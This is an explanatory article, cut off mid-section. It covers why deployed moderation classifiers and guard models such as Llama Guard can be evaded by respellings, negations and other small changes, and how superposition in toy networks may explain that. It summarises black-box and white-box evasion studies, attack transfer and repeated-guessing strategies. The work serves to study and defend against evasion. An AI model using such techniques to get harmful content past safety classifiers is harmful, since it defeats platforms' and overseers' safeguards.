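# Why deployed content-moderation classifiers can be evaded by small input changes, and whether findings from simplified models apply to them

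## What a moderation classifier does and what counts as evading it

Content moderation means enforcing an online service's rules on what people may post or ask for. Large services receive more material than their staff can review, so they use moderation classifiers, which are trained models that score how likely a text, image or video is to break a particular rule, such as a ban on hate speech or sexual imagery. Like all classifiers, these make mistakes. People can also evade them by changing a prohibited post slightly, for example by respelling one word. The change can lower the post's score enough for it to stay up, even though readers understand it the same way.

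Researchers disagree about why small input changes can evade moderation classifiers. Some attribute it to interference inside the network, where the representation of one property of the input can disturb the representation of another. Others point to the geometry of high-dimensional inputs, fragile patterns in the training data, or differences between that data and live traffic. Each explanation fits some failures better than others, and which failures are relevant depends on what the classifier does within a platform.

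### The path of one post

Suppose a user breaks a platform's rules by writing a post that demeans a religious group. The platform often first compares the post with material that moderators have already removed. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes software that acts on anything identical or very close to a known violation, which suits memes and campaigns copied millions of times. A newly written post has no match, so a classifier has to score it.

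A moderation classifier makes predictions about content, and a separate system acts on them. At Meta, one model predicts whether a post is hate speech, and an enforcement system then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to human reviewers. The social network Bluesky divides the work similarly, and outsiders can study it because Bluesky publishes its moderation decisions. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) audited 10.6 million labels that the network's default service put on posts in 2025. For images, a commercial classifier from the company Hive returns scores between 0 and 1 for about a hundred visual concepts. Bluesky's rule engine then uses fixed thresholds to turn some of those scores into labels. For example, a self-harm score of 0.96 or more triggers the self-harm label. These rules come from code that Bluesky released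 in 2024. When the researchers ran that code on 336 posts the service had labelled, it flagged 311, so it is probably close to what Bluesky still uses.

The median delay was 5.5 seconds for the automatic pornography label, against 8.4 days for the label "rude", which people apply by hand. Platforms have few reviewers, so they have to choose which posts to review first. Meta (2024) orders its queue by how much harm a post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulates a similar queue, in which software ranks posts by hatefulness and engagement and people review the top of the list. The share of posts that reaches a reviewer is the number moderators can read divided by the number users write. A post may therefore be reviewed in a language with many moderators for its volume of posts, while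 one with the same score in another language is not.

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a phased shift from human review to "AI-first enforcement", with people keeping the most consequential decisions. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees complained to the Guardian that the new systems misjudge nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts they should leave up. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10 percent more violations. Those figures are averages from the company's own tests, so the systems could still do poorly on the nuanced posts the employees described.

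If the post about the religious group stays up, other users can still report it, and either software or a reviewer then checks it again. Reviewers' decisions become training data for the next version of the classifier. A post that evades the classifier by scoring low may never reach a reviewer if nobody reports it, and then its correct label doesn't enter the training data this way.

### Guard models

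A guard model is a language model trained to label a user's prompt or an AI system's reply as safe or unsafe. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built one partly because existing tools for moderating posts did not distinguish users' requests from AI systems' replies, although detecting risk in each is a different task. Each tool also enforced a fixed policy, and developers could use it only through an API and could not retrain it.

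Llama Guard takes the policy as part of its input. The developer supplies a list of prohibited categories with descriptions, specifies whether to judge the user's or the system's messages, and adds the conversation. The model then generates the word "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the word is "unsafe", lists the categories violated. The probability of that first word serves as the score, so a guard model has a threshold like an image classifier. Some guard models have more than two grades. *Bielik Guard* (2026) describes Qwen3Guard as sorting content into safe, controversial and unsafe.

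Platforms can use the same method for posts. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) contrasts the traditional pipeline, in which human annotators follow guidelines to label examples that train a model, with one in which the guidelines go straight into a language model's prompt. With either method, an altered post has to stay intelligible to human readers, while an altered prompt has to stay intelligible to the AI system behind the guard, so a change that works in one case may not work in the other.

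### Scores, thresholds and boundaries

A platform that removes every post scoring 0.80 or above will delete the post about the religious group if it scores 0.83. A change that lowers the score by 0.04, to 0.79, keeps the post up, even though the classifier still rates it as very probably hateful. The change only has to bring the score below the threshold, which is much easier than making the abuse look harmless.

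Narrow margins also occur in ordinary traffic. Singh and colleagues found 36 unsafe image posts that Bluesky's automated system had missed. In 22 of them, a score that Bluesky's rules use was between 0.55 and its threshold. The other 14 scored high only on concepts that Bluesky had no rule for. The auditors point out that Bluesky's rules treat a post scoring 0.89 on sexual activity the same as one scoring 0.10.

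The platform could lower its threshold, at a price. Take 10,000 posts of which 200 break the rules, with invented but plausible results:

| Removal threshold | Violations removed | Violations missed | Harmless posts removed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 170 | 30 | 150 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 0.80 | 130 | 70 | 40 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 0.95 | 70 | 130 | 5 | 0.93 | 0.35 |

Precision is the share of removed posts that were violations, and recall is the share of violations that the platform removed. At a threshold of 0.60, our post's score would have to fall by more than 0.23 for the post to stay up, which makes evasion harder, but the platform would also remove 110 more harmless posts than it does at 0.80. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the classifier has to rank posts better, and even that may not be enough. *Safety Reconstructed*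 (2026) compares guard models and finds that Qwen3Guard ranks examples best on average across all thresholds, but has a lower F1 than another model on two sets of prompts. F1 combines precision and recall at the threshold in use.

Recall, the share of violations a system catches, is more useful than accuracy for measuring evasion, because violations are rare and accuracy can stay high even when a system misses them. In a random sample of 1,000 Bluesky posts, the auditors judged 27 unsafe, so a system that passed every post would have been 97.3 percent accurate. Bluesky had labelled 6 of the 27, a recall of 0.22. However, 27 posts are too few for a precise estimate, and most of the misses were in categories that people label by hand.

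The score comes out of a neural network, which turns the input into a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list, its activations, from the one before. A list of 1,000 activations is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and researchers usually model a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, as a direction in that space. The further the activations reach along the direction for "insult", say, the more strongly the network represents an insult. (A layer may represent more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition.) In a common design the last step takes a weighted sum of the final activations, $z = w \cdot h + b$, and squeezes it into a score between 0 and 1:

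$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, and training fixes the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. A score of 0.80 corresponds to $z \approx 1.39$ and a score of 0.83 to $z \approx 1.59$, so the change has to move $z$ by about 0.2. A post at 0.99 has $z \approx 4.60$ and would need a shift of 3.2, sixteen times as much. Differences between scores near 1 therefore understate the differences in $z$.

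The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the output switches from one label to the other, here those that score exactly 0.80. A platform can move the boundary by changing its threshold, without retraining the classifier.

### Adversarial examples and the budget for change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that the classifier mislabels it, although the correct label stays the same. The case that matters most in moderation is evasion, in which violating content is changed so that the classifier scores it as acceptable. The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses "evasion" more broadly, for any attack that alters inputs to a finished model to change its predictions. People who post harmless comments have no reason to want them flagged, as *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos, 2020) observes, so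 the narrower sense is usually enough for moderation.

A changed input counts as an evasion only if its correct label stays the same. Meta gives the example of a misleading health image that exists in three versions: the original, a screenshot of it with a computer's menu bar along the top, and a near-copy in which two altered words make the headline true. If the classifier misses the screenshot, the effect is that of an evasion. The third image is just as close to the original, but it is no longer a violation, so the classifier is right to pass it.

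Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, a limit on how much the attacker may change. For images the limit is usually on a norm, which measures the size of the change across all pixels. Under the maximum norm ($L_\infty$) with a limit of 8, no colour value may move by more than 8 on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The Euclidean norm ($L_2$) instead limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a large change to a few pixels can count as much as a slight change to all of them. With a tight limit, researchers can assume that the picture still shows the same thing.

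Changing one letter can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a thorough rewrite can preserve it, so the budget for text is a set of edits that preserve the meaning for a reader, and somebody has to judge whether they do. Kurita and colleagues asked ten people to rate the toxicity of 200 comments in original or altered form, never showing both versions to the same person. The original was rated more toxic in 14 percent of cases, and the overall difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that the changes largely preserved toxicity, but two ratings for each version are too few to be conclusive. Ye, Le and Lee (2023), in *NoisyHate*, put respellings collected from social media into existing comments and had five crowd workers assess each sentence. The workers accepted 1,339 of 1,707, or 78.4 percent. Without this kind of check, an attack study may count garbled sentences as successful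 evasions.

Even a well-chosen budget describes only part of what a real evader can do. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) distinguishes attackers who must start from a given input, and may make only imperceptible or content-preserving changes to it, from attackers who may submit anything that carries the intended content. People who write their own abusive messages belong to the second group. According to *SoK* (2024), a survey of what attackers know and can do, research has mostly studied the first group and has only recently turned to attackers with more freedom.

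Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after the worst change found within the budget. A weak search misses damaging changes and makes the model look more robust than it is. A common defense is adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked inputs with their correct labels. Kurita and colleagues warn that it requires some knowledge of the coming attack and can lower performance on clean text.

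How well an attacker can search for inputs that evade a classifier depends on their access to it. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate which changes lower the score fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights and can at most submit inputs and observe the results. Platform users normally have only black-box access, and often see only whether a post stays up. Anyone who downloads a guard model with public weights, such as Llama Guard, can mount a white-box attack on it.

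### Hard cases

Whether a misspelling counts as an adversarial example depends on the writer's intent. A slur respelled to get past the filter is an adversarial example if it succeeds, while the same string typed by accident is an ordinary classifier error. Kurita and colleagues draw the same distinction, noting that the people who wrote their source comments faced no toxicity filter and so had no motive to disguise anything. Intent doesn't change what the network computes, but it does affect how often a weakness turns up and whether people look for more.

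A full paraphrase that still violates the policy but that the classifier misses is also an adversarial example, if the writer reworded the post to evade the classifier. But a paraphrase changes many letters and words, so an explanation of why tiny perturbations succeed may not explain why a paraphrase does.

People who coin a slang term to dodge a filter are evading it, but as the term spreads, others often adopt it because it has become the normal word in their circle. When the classifier misses these later users' posts, the cause is distribution shift rather than evasion, meaning that its training data differs from the data it now receives.

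Quotation usually produces the opposite error, in which the classifier flags a permitted post. Under most policies, a post that repeats an insult in order to condemn it has a different correct label from the insult itself, so a classifier that flags it has made an ordinary error. Singh and colleagues found that Bluesky had applied a self-harm label to a group of posts containing the 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back, which users had shared to protest the erasure of the history of slavery. If a user only pretends to quote abuse and the quotation marks get it past the classifier, that is evasion. Where the rules do not specify whether a slur may appear in quotation, there is no correct label yet, and the disagreement is about the policy.

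Some posts cannot be judged without the rest of their thread. "You people never learn" may be a joke between friends or contempt for a minority. The Bluesky auditors, who read each post in isolation, agreed with the service's labels on 90.9 percent of posts that opened a thread but only 71.5 percent of replies, and often noted that they needed more context. If the thread would settle the question but the classifier never receives it, a wrong label is an ordinary error caused by missing information. If people who have read the whole thread still disagree, the dispute is over the policy or its wording. Annotators disagree in the same way, so these disputes affect the classifier's training labels, and they cluster near the boundary. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, 38 percent of the posts with the very highest hate scores were offensive without targeting a protected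 group. Removing them would be an ordinary error under a policy that covers only protected groups, but correct under a broader one.

### Two meanings of "transfer"

Researchers use "transfer" for two things that are easily confused. Attack transfer means that an adversarial example succeeds on a model other than the one it was made for. Ye and colleagues trained their own classifier to find the word that mattered most in each comment, replaced that word with a respelling, and tested the result on Perspective, a commercial toxicity scorer whose workings they could not inspect. A later version of the same service also counts as another model. In 2022, Ye and colleagues resubmitted to Perspective four altered sentences whose scores earlier studies had lowered to between 0.07 and 0.27, and the new scores were between 0.55 and 0.88.

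Carry-over concerns whether findings about one model also hold for another. A researcher may show that overlapping features cause the vulnerability of a network small enough to analyse completely. Testing whether the same cause operates in a moderation classifier with millions of parameters takes measurements inside the larger model, or at least predictions that a rival explanation would not make. Attack transfer does not guarantee that findings carry over, nor does carry-over guarantee that attacks transfer. An attack may work on two production classifiers because both learned from similar data, regardless of what a toy model's features do. A mechanism found in a toy model may also operate in a production system that no attack made on the toy model could fool.

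## How often deployed moderation systems fail on small changes

Outsiders can rarely test a platform's own moderation classifier, so much of the public evidence comes from services that let anyone submit text and see the result. Researchers have most often studied Perspective, a toxicity scorer that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 for publishers and online communities. Its developers trained it on millions of comments, each rated by a panel of ten people. Its score estimates how likely a comment is to be rude or disrespectful enough to drive others out of a discussion. By 2021 it was handling about 500 million requests a day, according to OODA Loop, so a weakness in it could affect many conversations.

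### Perspective from 2017 to its closure

In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) tested Perspective soon after its launch. On 24 February 2017 they took nine insulting phrases that Perspective's website offered as examples and slightly altered the spelling or punctuation of the abusive words. The original phrases had scored between 79 and 91 percent, with an average of 85, and the altered ones scored between 2 and 20 percent, with an average of 14. The researchers had only black-box access. Only they judged whether the altered phrases kept their meaning, though the changes were so slight that few readers would disagree.

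They then added a negation to the same nine phrases, for example changing "stupid" to "not stupid". This reversed the meaning but lowered the average score by only about 9 points, to 76, whereas the earlier changes had lowered it by about 72 points while keeping the meaning the same. Perspective's score evidently depended much more on recognising certain words than on the meaning of the sentence.

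The attacker in this study keeps trying changes until one works, so nine successes out of nine is not a failure rate. Hosseini and colleagues found Perspective somewhat robust when they altered toxic words at random. HateCheck, a set of test sentences covering 29 kinds of hateful and deceptively similar harmless content, is a better guide to how Perspective handles changes that were not selected to fool it. VentureBeat's *researchers find machine learning models still struggle to detect hate speech* gives Perspective's accuracy on several kinds of respelled hate as 68 to 74 percent. All of those sentences were hateful, so Perspective missed 26 to 32 percent of them.

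The two results are compatible. If each altered version of a post has a 30 percent chance of getting through, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five gets through is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83.$$

The figure is rough because respellings of the same word are not really independent, but a classifier that catches most disguised insults can still fail against a user who tries several times. Hosseini and colleagues also noticed that a change that hid a word in one phrase usually hid it in others, so later users don't have to repeat the search.

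Perspective changed over the years. In 2022, Ye and colleagues resubmitted four altered sentences from the original studies, which scored much higher than before. A site that removed comments at 0.80 would still have let the lowest-scoring one through. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) tested Perspective on a new benchmark after a major model update and still found serious shortcomings in several categories of toxic language. They also compared it with GPT-3, a general-purpose language model that they prompted to do the same job.

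*Not-in-Perspective* (2026) is more pessimistic, stating that Perspective had not significantly improved since the 2017 attack. However, the paper is about negated insults, while Ye and colleagues resubmitted altered wording, and an update can fix one weakness without fixing the other. The paper also says that its check took place at the beginning of the research, which may have been well before 2026.

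Perspective is still running in October 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the service will stay active until 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw stopped taking access requests in February. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, treat the closure as a loss of measurement infrastructure, because researchers also used the scores to study online discussion and evaluate language models. Once the service closes, outsiders will no longer be able to repeat the 2017 test on it.

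### Recall on thousands of altered comments

Nine phrases are too few to estimate a failure rate. Kurita and colleagues altered two whole test sets, one of about 64,000 Wikipedia comments and one of 860 tweets. They trained the classifiers themselves, so their results apply to common designs of the time rather than to any system in use. Their simulated attacker has no access to the model's weights or scores. It learns from public data which words people associate with toxicity, then disguises those words and adds harmless ones to the comment. The table gives each classifier's recall.

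| Classifier | Wikipedia, original | Wikipedia, altered | Tweets, original | Tweets, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on word counts | 0.822 | 0.344 | 0.621 | 0.246 |
| fastText-based network | 0.902 | 0.485 | 0.633 | 0.350 |
| ELMo-based network | 0.887 | 0.569 | 0.596 | 0.350 |
| BERT-based network | 0.914 | 0.597 | 0.721 | 0.342 |

Recall dropped by nearly 50 percent in some cases according to the paper's introduction, and by more than 50 percent according to its abstract. Both figures are relative losses. On tweets, the recall of the classifier based on BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on general text, fell from 0.721 to 0.342. That is a drop of 38 percentage points, or a loss of 53 percent of the posts it used to catch.

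BERT outperformed the two older networks on unaltered tweets, but its recall under attack was about the same as theirs. The remaining difference of 0.008 is negligible given that there were only 860 tweets, of which perhaps a third were offensive. BERT kept a small lead on the Wikipedia comments. A classifier that does better on ordinary text may therefore be no better on disguised text, and a platform that tests only on ordinary text would not detect this.

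The attack was also weaker than it could have been. The automatically compiled word list missed some plainly toxic words, so they were left unchanged and even the word-counting classifier could still recognise them. Kurita and colleagues expected a better list to make the attack more effective. However, the human check described earlier was small, and some of the altered texts may have been harder to read than anything a real user would post.

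### Spellings that people really use

*Perturbations in the Wild* similarly argues that many automatic attacks distort the original meaning and that readers can easily tell a machine made them. It instead extracts alterations from sentences that people have written online and uses those to test classifiers.

NoisyHate, the dataset by Ye and colleagues, also uses spellings written by people, but the researchers inserted them into existing comments, so no user posted the resulting sentences. Crowd workers rejected some of these sentences, perhaps because a respelling that is obvious in one sentence can be puzzling in another. It is also unknown how many of the original writers were trying to get past a filter rather than joking or following a fashion.

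Ye and colleagues tested the accepted sentences on Perspective and on classifiers based on BERT and its successor RoBERTa. They reported that human-written respellings still worked against all of them. They also tried using software to restore the standard spelling before classification. Hosseini and colleagues had suggested that defense in 2017 but warned that it could produce more false alarms.

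The 2025 version of the study, also by Ye and colleagues, concludes that human-written alterations differ in their characteristics from algorithm-generated ones. This doesn't establish which kind is harder, because an alteration can be hard for the classifier or for the reader. An algorithm that repeatedly queries a classifier selects the changes that classifier gets wrong, so its examples should be harder for that classifier than spellings nobody chose with it in mind. The human spellings have the advantage that actual readers have understood them. Some are common enough to have entered a classifier's training data, while others became popular only after training ended.

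Tests with machine-made changes probably overstate how often a casual user gets past moderation, while tests with spellings found in real use probably understate what a determined user can do.

### Twitch's AutoMod

Perspective only supplies a score, and each site decides what to do with it. AutoMod, the chat filter of the live-streaming platform Twitch, itself holds back suspicious messages from viewers until a moderator allows or rejects them. Researchers can test the live system without exposing the public to abuse by opening a stream that nobody else watches. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, sent AutoMod about 300,000 messages in December 2024 and January 2025.

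To measure the effect of small changes, the researchers chose 50 offensive fragments by hand, all of which AutoMod caught in their original form. They then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, alter the fragments subtly in six ways, and assumed that the meaning was preserved. For some kinds of change, recall fell from 100 percent to 4 percent, or 2 fragments out of 50. With so few fragments, the true figure could be as high as about 14 percent, but AutoMod would still miss about 86 percent of such fragments. AutoMod did much better on certain frequent slurs, which it recognised under all but one kind of alteration, so Twitch may have given those words special attention.

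With all the filters for discrimination at their strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22 percent of unaltered hateful messages from four research datasets. Even among posts that every annotator had called offensive, it caught 19 percent. In two collections of implicit hate, which relies on stereotypes and insinuation, it caught 6 and 7 percent. The researchers used a language model to look for swear words in the missed messages and found none in about 90 percent of them.

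To test whether AutoMod mainly looks for slurs, researchers took 110 offensive messages that it had missed and replaced the neutral names of groups with slurs for the same groups. AutoMod then caught every one. It also wrongly held back harmless messages. When GPT-4o wrote educational or supportive sentences around sensitive words, AutoMod held back 89.5 percent of them at a middle setting and 98.5 percent at the strictest. Perspective showed a similar pattern in 2017. A filter that depends this heavily on particular words will miss an insult whose key word is misspelled and will also block harmless uses of that word.

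Raising the strictness hardly helped with implicit hate. On one of the two collections, recall rose from 5.3 percent at the lowest active setting to 6.4 percent at the highest. A stricter setting should have caught more of the missed messages if many had scored just under the threshold. They probably scored far below the threshold, in which case the remedy is a classifier that ranks messages differently.

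Other software could recognise much of this material. The researchers gave seven openly available language models Twitch's community guidelines, without examples, and tested them on a balanced sample of 10,000 messages. The models' recall was between 0.72 and 0.86, against 0.24 for AutoMod. A chat filter has to decide almost instantly, which limits how large a model Twitch can run on every message. The comparison used messages as the datasets supplied them, so it does not show that the seven models would withstand deliberate respelling.

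Newer systems can also miss disguised text. In a June 2026 test, thirteen moderation systems detected less than 1 percent of altered harmful messages, while human readers recognised more than 86 percent of them.

### Images and official error figures

Independent measurements of image moderation don't directly show how often small changes cause failures. In the Bluesky audit described earlier, the missed images were ordinary user posts that the auditors had not altered. Some were near misses, which suggests that small changes could matter. Measuring an evasion rate would require altering images that the system already catches and resubmitting them, as Shukla and colleagues did with text.

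Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services to report on their automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and its possible rate of error. The reported error rate can omit posts that evaded the classifier. For example, a company might count only the removals it reversed after users appealed. That count would include harmless posts taken down by mistake but not abusive posts that evaded the classifier, because there was no removal to appeal.

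To estimate how many violations it missed, a company needs people to read a random sample of the posts it left up. To separate evasion from ordinary error, it must also mark which of the missed violations were disguised. Meta's comparison of its new systems with human reviewers does not separate the two.

### From a test result to a platform's failure rate

AutoMod's 4 percent does not mean that 96 percent of abuse on Twitch gets through because of misspellings. Suppose a share $q$ of the violating posts on a platform is disguised, and the classifier catches a share $r_p$ of the plain ones and $r_d$ of the disguised ones. Its overall recall is then

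$$R = (1 - q)\,r_p + q\,r_d.$$

If a classifier catches 80 percent of plain violations ($r_p = 0.80$) and 4 percent of disguised ones ($r_d = 0.04$), its overall recall is 0.76 when 5 percent of violations are disguised and 0.42 when half are. Attack studies measure $r_d$. The share of violations that are disguised, $q$, depends on how many users disguise what they write, and it can rise after a platform starts enforcing its rules. A platform that improves its detection of plain abuse may find that more of the remaining abuse is disguised.

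Testing only the classifier also leaves out the moderation system's other defenses. Twitch repeatedly banned the accounts that Shukla and colleagues used to send their messages, so the team had to create about 30. They suspect that anti-fraud measures triggered the bans, rather than the content of the messages. An ordinary user who gets past AutoMod could lose an account in the same way. Viewers can also report a message, and a stream's moderators can delete it, but the test streams had no audience. As another defense, Hosseini and colleagues proposed temporarily suspending users after several failed attempts, which would make the repeated guessing in their own attack harder.

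These other layers work less well where speed matters. A live chat message has usually done its harm by the time a moderator removes it, while an hour's delay may be acceptable for a comment on an old article. So the same classifier failure can have different consequences on different platforms, or in different parts of one platform.

Published results can also go out of date. Shukla and colleagues tested AutoMod in the winter of 2024–25 and told Twitch about their findings before publication, so Twitch may have changed the system since. Even when a system improves on published examples, it is hard to tell whether the improvement extends to new ones. Perspective's higher scores on four well-known altered sentences could come from a general improvement or from similar examples in its training data. The new respellings that Ye and colleagues tried still evaded it.

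## How interference between features makes a network vulnerable

The tests of Perspective and AutoMod showed that small changes defeat moderation classifiers, but they could not show what goes wrong inside the network. One explanation is that features interfere with each other. When a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, some of their directions have to overlap, so a change in one feature also shifts the values the network computes for others. This interference is usually too weak to matter, but an attacker can choose changes whose effects add up.

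Most of the evidence comes from toy models, which are networks so small that researchers know every feature and its direction. They are too simple to moderate a real platform, but researchers can use them to vary the overlap between features and see how the errors change.

### How overlap distorts a readout

Let $a_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in a given input and $v_i$ its direction, scaled to length 1. The layer's activations are the sum

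$$h = \sum_i a_i v_i.$$

Later layers have to recover individual features from $h$. The simplest way is to take the dot product of $h$ with the feature's direction, which means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. For feature $j$ this gives

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The first term is the correct reading, and the sum after it is the interference. Two directions have a dot product of 0 if they are perpendicular, 1 if they are identical and −1 if they are opposite. The interference is zero if all the directions are perpendicular, but a layer with 20 dimensions can have only 20 mutually perpendicular directions, so a 21st must overlap with at least one of them.

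Overlap does little harm while inputs are sparse, meaning that each contains only a few of the possible features. Suppose that 100 other features each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.1, some positively and some negatively. An ordinary post that contains two of them at strength 0.5 shifts the reading of $j$ by at most 0.1. An attacker could instead change all 100 by just 0.05, raising those that overlap positively and lowering the rest. Each change would shift the reading by only 0.005, but together they would shift it by 0.5. If the attacker chose the directions at random, most of the contributions would cancel, and the shift would typically be about 0.05.

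A network can suppress weak interference by subtracting a small constant from each reading and replacing negative results with zero. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point out that this works only while the total interference stays small. The total nearly always stays small in natural data, because the combinations of features that would make it large hardly ever occur. They add that an attack's effect can grow through a deep network, because false readings in one layer become inputs to the next, where the features overlap again.

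### A worked example with three categories

Suppose a small classifier sorts posts into hate speech, political argument and sport, and its last layer has only two dimensions. It uses the directions $v_1 = (1, 0)$ for hate speech, $v_2 = (0, 1)$ for political argument and $v_3 = (-0.8, -0.6)$ for sport, both to represent the evidence for each category and to compute that category's score. It then picks the category with the highest score.

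A post arrives with evidence of 0.50 for hate speech, 0.45 for political argument and none for sport. The activations are $(0.50, 0.45)$, and the classifier correctly chooses hate speech. The writer then adds some sporting content, which raises the third input to 0.30 and leaves the other two alone. The activations become

$$h = (0.50 - 0.8 \times 0.30,\; 0.45 - 0.6 \times 0.30) = (0.26, 0.27).$$

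| Category | Evidence before | Score before | Evidence after | Score after | Score after, with a third dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Political argument | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Sport | 0 | −0.67 | 0.30 | −0.37 | 0.30 |

The classifier now labels the post political argument, although the post still contains more evidence of hate speech than of anything else. Sport's own score is too low for the classifier to choose that label. But each unit of sporting content lowers the hate speech score by 0.8 and the political argument score by only 0.6, which narrows the gap between them by 0.2. The gap was only 0.05 at first, so any sporting content above 0.25 reverses the order. With a third dimension, sport could have a direction perpendicular to the other two, and adding sporting content would not affect the comparison between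 them.

The error comes from the uneven overlap between the directions. If the three directions were 120 degrees apart, every pair would have a dot product of −0.5, so sport would lower the other two scores equally. The altered post would then score 0.125 for hate speech, 0.05 for political argument and −0.175 for sport, and the classifier would correctly label it hate speech. This even arrangement is possible for at most one more category than there are dimensions. With more categories, a network that only adds up weighted inputs cannot compare every pair without irrelevant evidence influencing some of the comparisons.

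Training may not correct the uneven arrangement, because the inputs that expose it are rare. If each of the three features occurs independently in 2 percent of posts, all three occur together in about 8 posts per million. A network gains more from representing an extra feature than it loses on those few posts. But someone trying to evade the classifier can deliberately write a post that contains all three.

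### Vulnerability grows as features crowd together

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) first measured how this crowding affects vulnerability in a toy model. The network receives a list of artificial features, compresses it into fewer dimensions and is trained to reconstruct the list. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. When most features are nonzero in every input, a network with two dimensions represents the two most important features and drops the others. When inputs are sparse, it can represent five features, arranged as a pentagon.

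The researchers calculated how much each input contributes to the reconstruction of each feature. Without superposition, the weights are $(1, 0, 0, 0, \ldots)$, so only the feature's own input contributes. With superposition, they are more like $(1, \epsilon, -\epsilon, \epsilon, \ldots)$, and the small entries come only from interference. An attacker can exploit all of these entries at once. More training data wouldn't necessarily remove them, because superposition can be the best solution for sparse data even with unlimited examples.

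Elhage and colleagues first searched for attacks by gradient descent, following the change that increases the error fastest. This worked poorly because the network sets negative outputs to zero. On very sparse inputs, nearly all the outputs were zero and small input changes did not move them, so the search had no gradient to follow. They instead calculated the best attack on each feature directly and used the most damaging one, limiting the change to 10 percent of the average input's length. As superposition formed, vulnerability more than tripled, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

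The readout equation suggests why the two should rise together. If all directions have length 1 and nothing cuts off the outputs, a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ can change the reading of feature $j$ by at most

$$\epsilon \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (v_j \cdot v_i)^2}.$$

The sum under the root includes feature $j$ itself, which contributes 1. The sum equals the number of features per dimension, as Elhage and colleagues define it for a single feature, so the largest possible squared error grows in proportion to that number. For 100 directions in 20 dimensions, the average of the sum over all the directions must be at least 5.

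Even so, Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, and noted that other compelling theories don't involve it. They also found that adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it required attacks with 80 percent of the length of the input, which are not small changes.

Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment with 100 features compressed into 20 hidden units. They trained 30 networks, varying the share of features present in a typical input from 100% to 10%. When they repeated the earlier team's attack, vulnerability had a correlation of about 0.99 with the number of features per dimension. This correlation is limited evidence because one setting, the sparsity of the data, controlled both quantities. Sparsity also changed the inputs used to test each network. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should, if anything,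 make the networks trained on sparser data look safer, since fewer outputs are active and open to attack.

For their main results, Gorton and Lewis used a gradient attack with a little random noise added to keep the search from getting stuck at zero. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a sharp dip when the features formed antipodal pairs, in which two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions. They do not explain the dip. One possible reason is that all interference within a pair is negative. Raising one feature pushes the reading of an absent partner below zero, and the network then sets that reading to zero, so no false feature appears. The dip suggests that the arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as their number.

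They also tested the relationship in reverse by adversarially training new networks, which became more robust and represented fewer features per dimension. In one comparison, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. The sparsity of the data stayed the same, so it cannot account for the change. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so adversarial training may also have helped in some other way.

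*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found cases in which adversarial training had the opposite effect on superposition. The paper measures superposition by estimating how many neurons a layer would need to represent its features without interference, and comparing that with the number it has. It makes this estimate with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break a layer's activations into a few active features at a time. Adversarial training could increase the number of features while making the network more robust when the task was simple for the network's size, but the number fell when the task strained the network's capacity. If a network can become more robust while gaining features, the number of features alone can't predict how vulnerable it is.

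### Predicting the attack from the directions

If interference causes the errors, the features' directions should also determine which changes to the input are most damaging. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this with an argmax task, in which the correct answer is always known. They divided the input into equal-sized groups of numbers, one for each class, and the correct class was the one whose group had the largest total. The network had to compress the input into a layer with fewer dimensions than there were classes, then identify the correct class.

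With this task, anyone can add up the groups again after an attack to check that the correct answer is still the same, so nobody has to judge whether the input still means the same thing.

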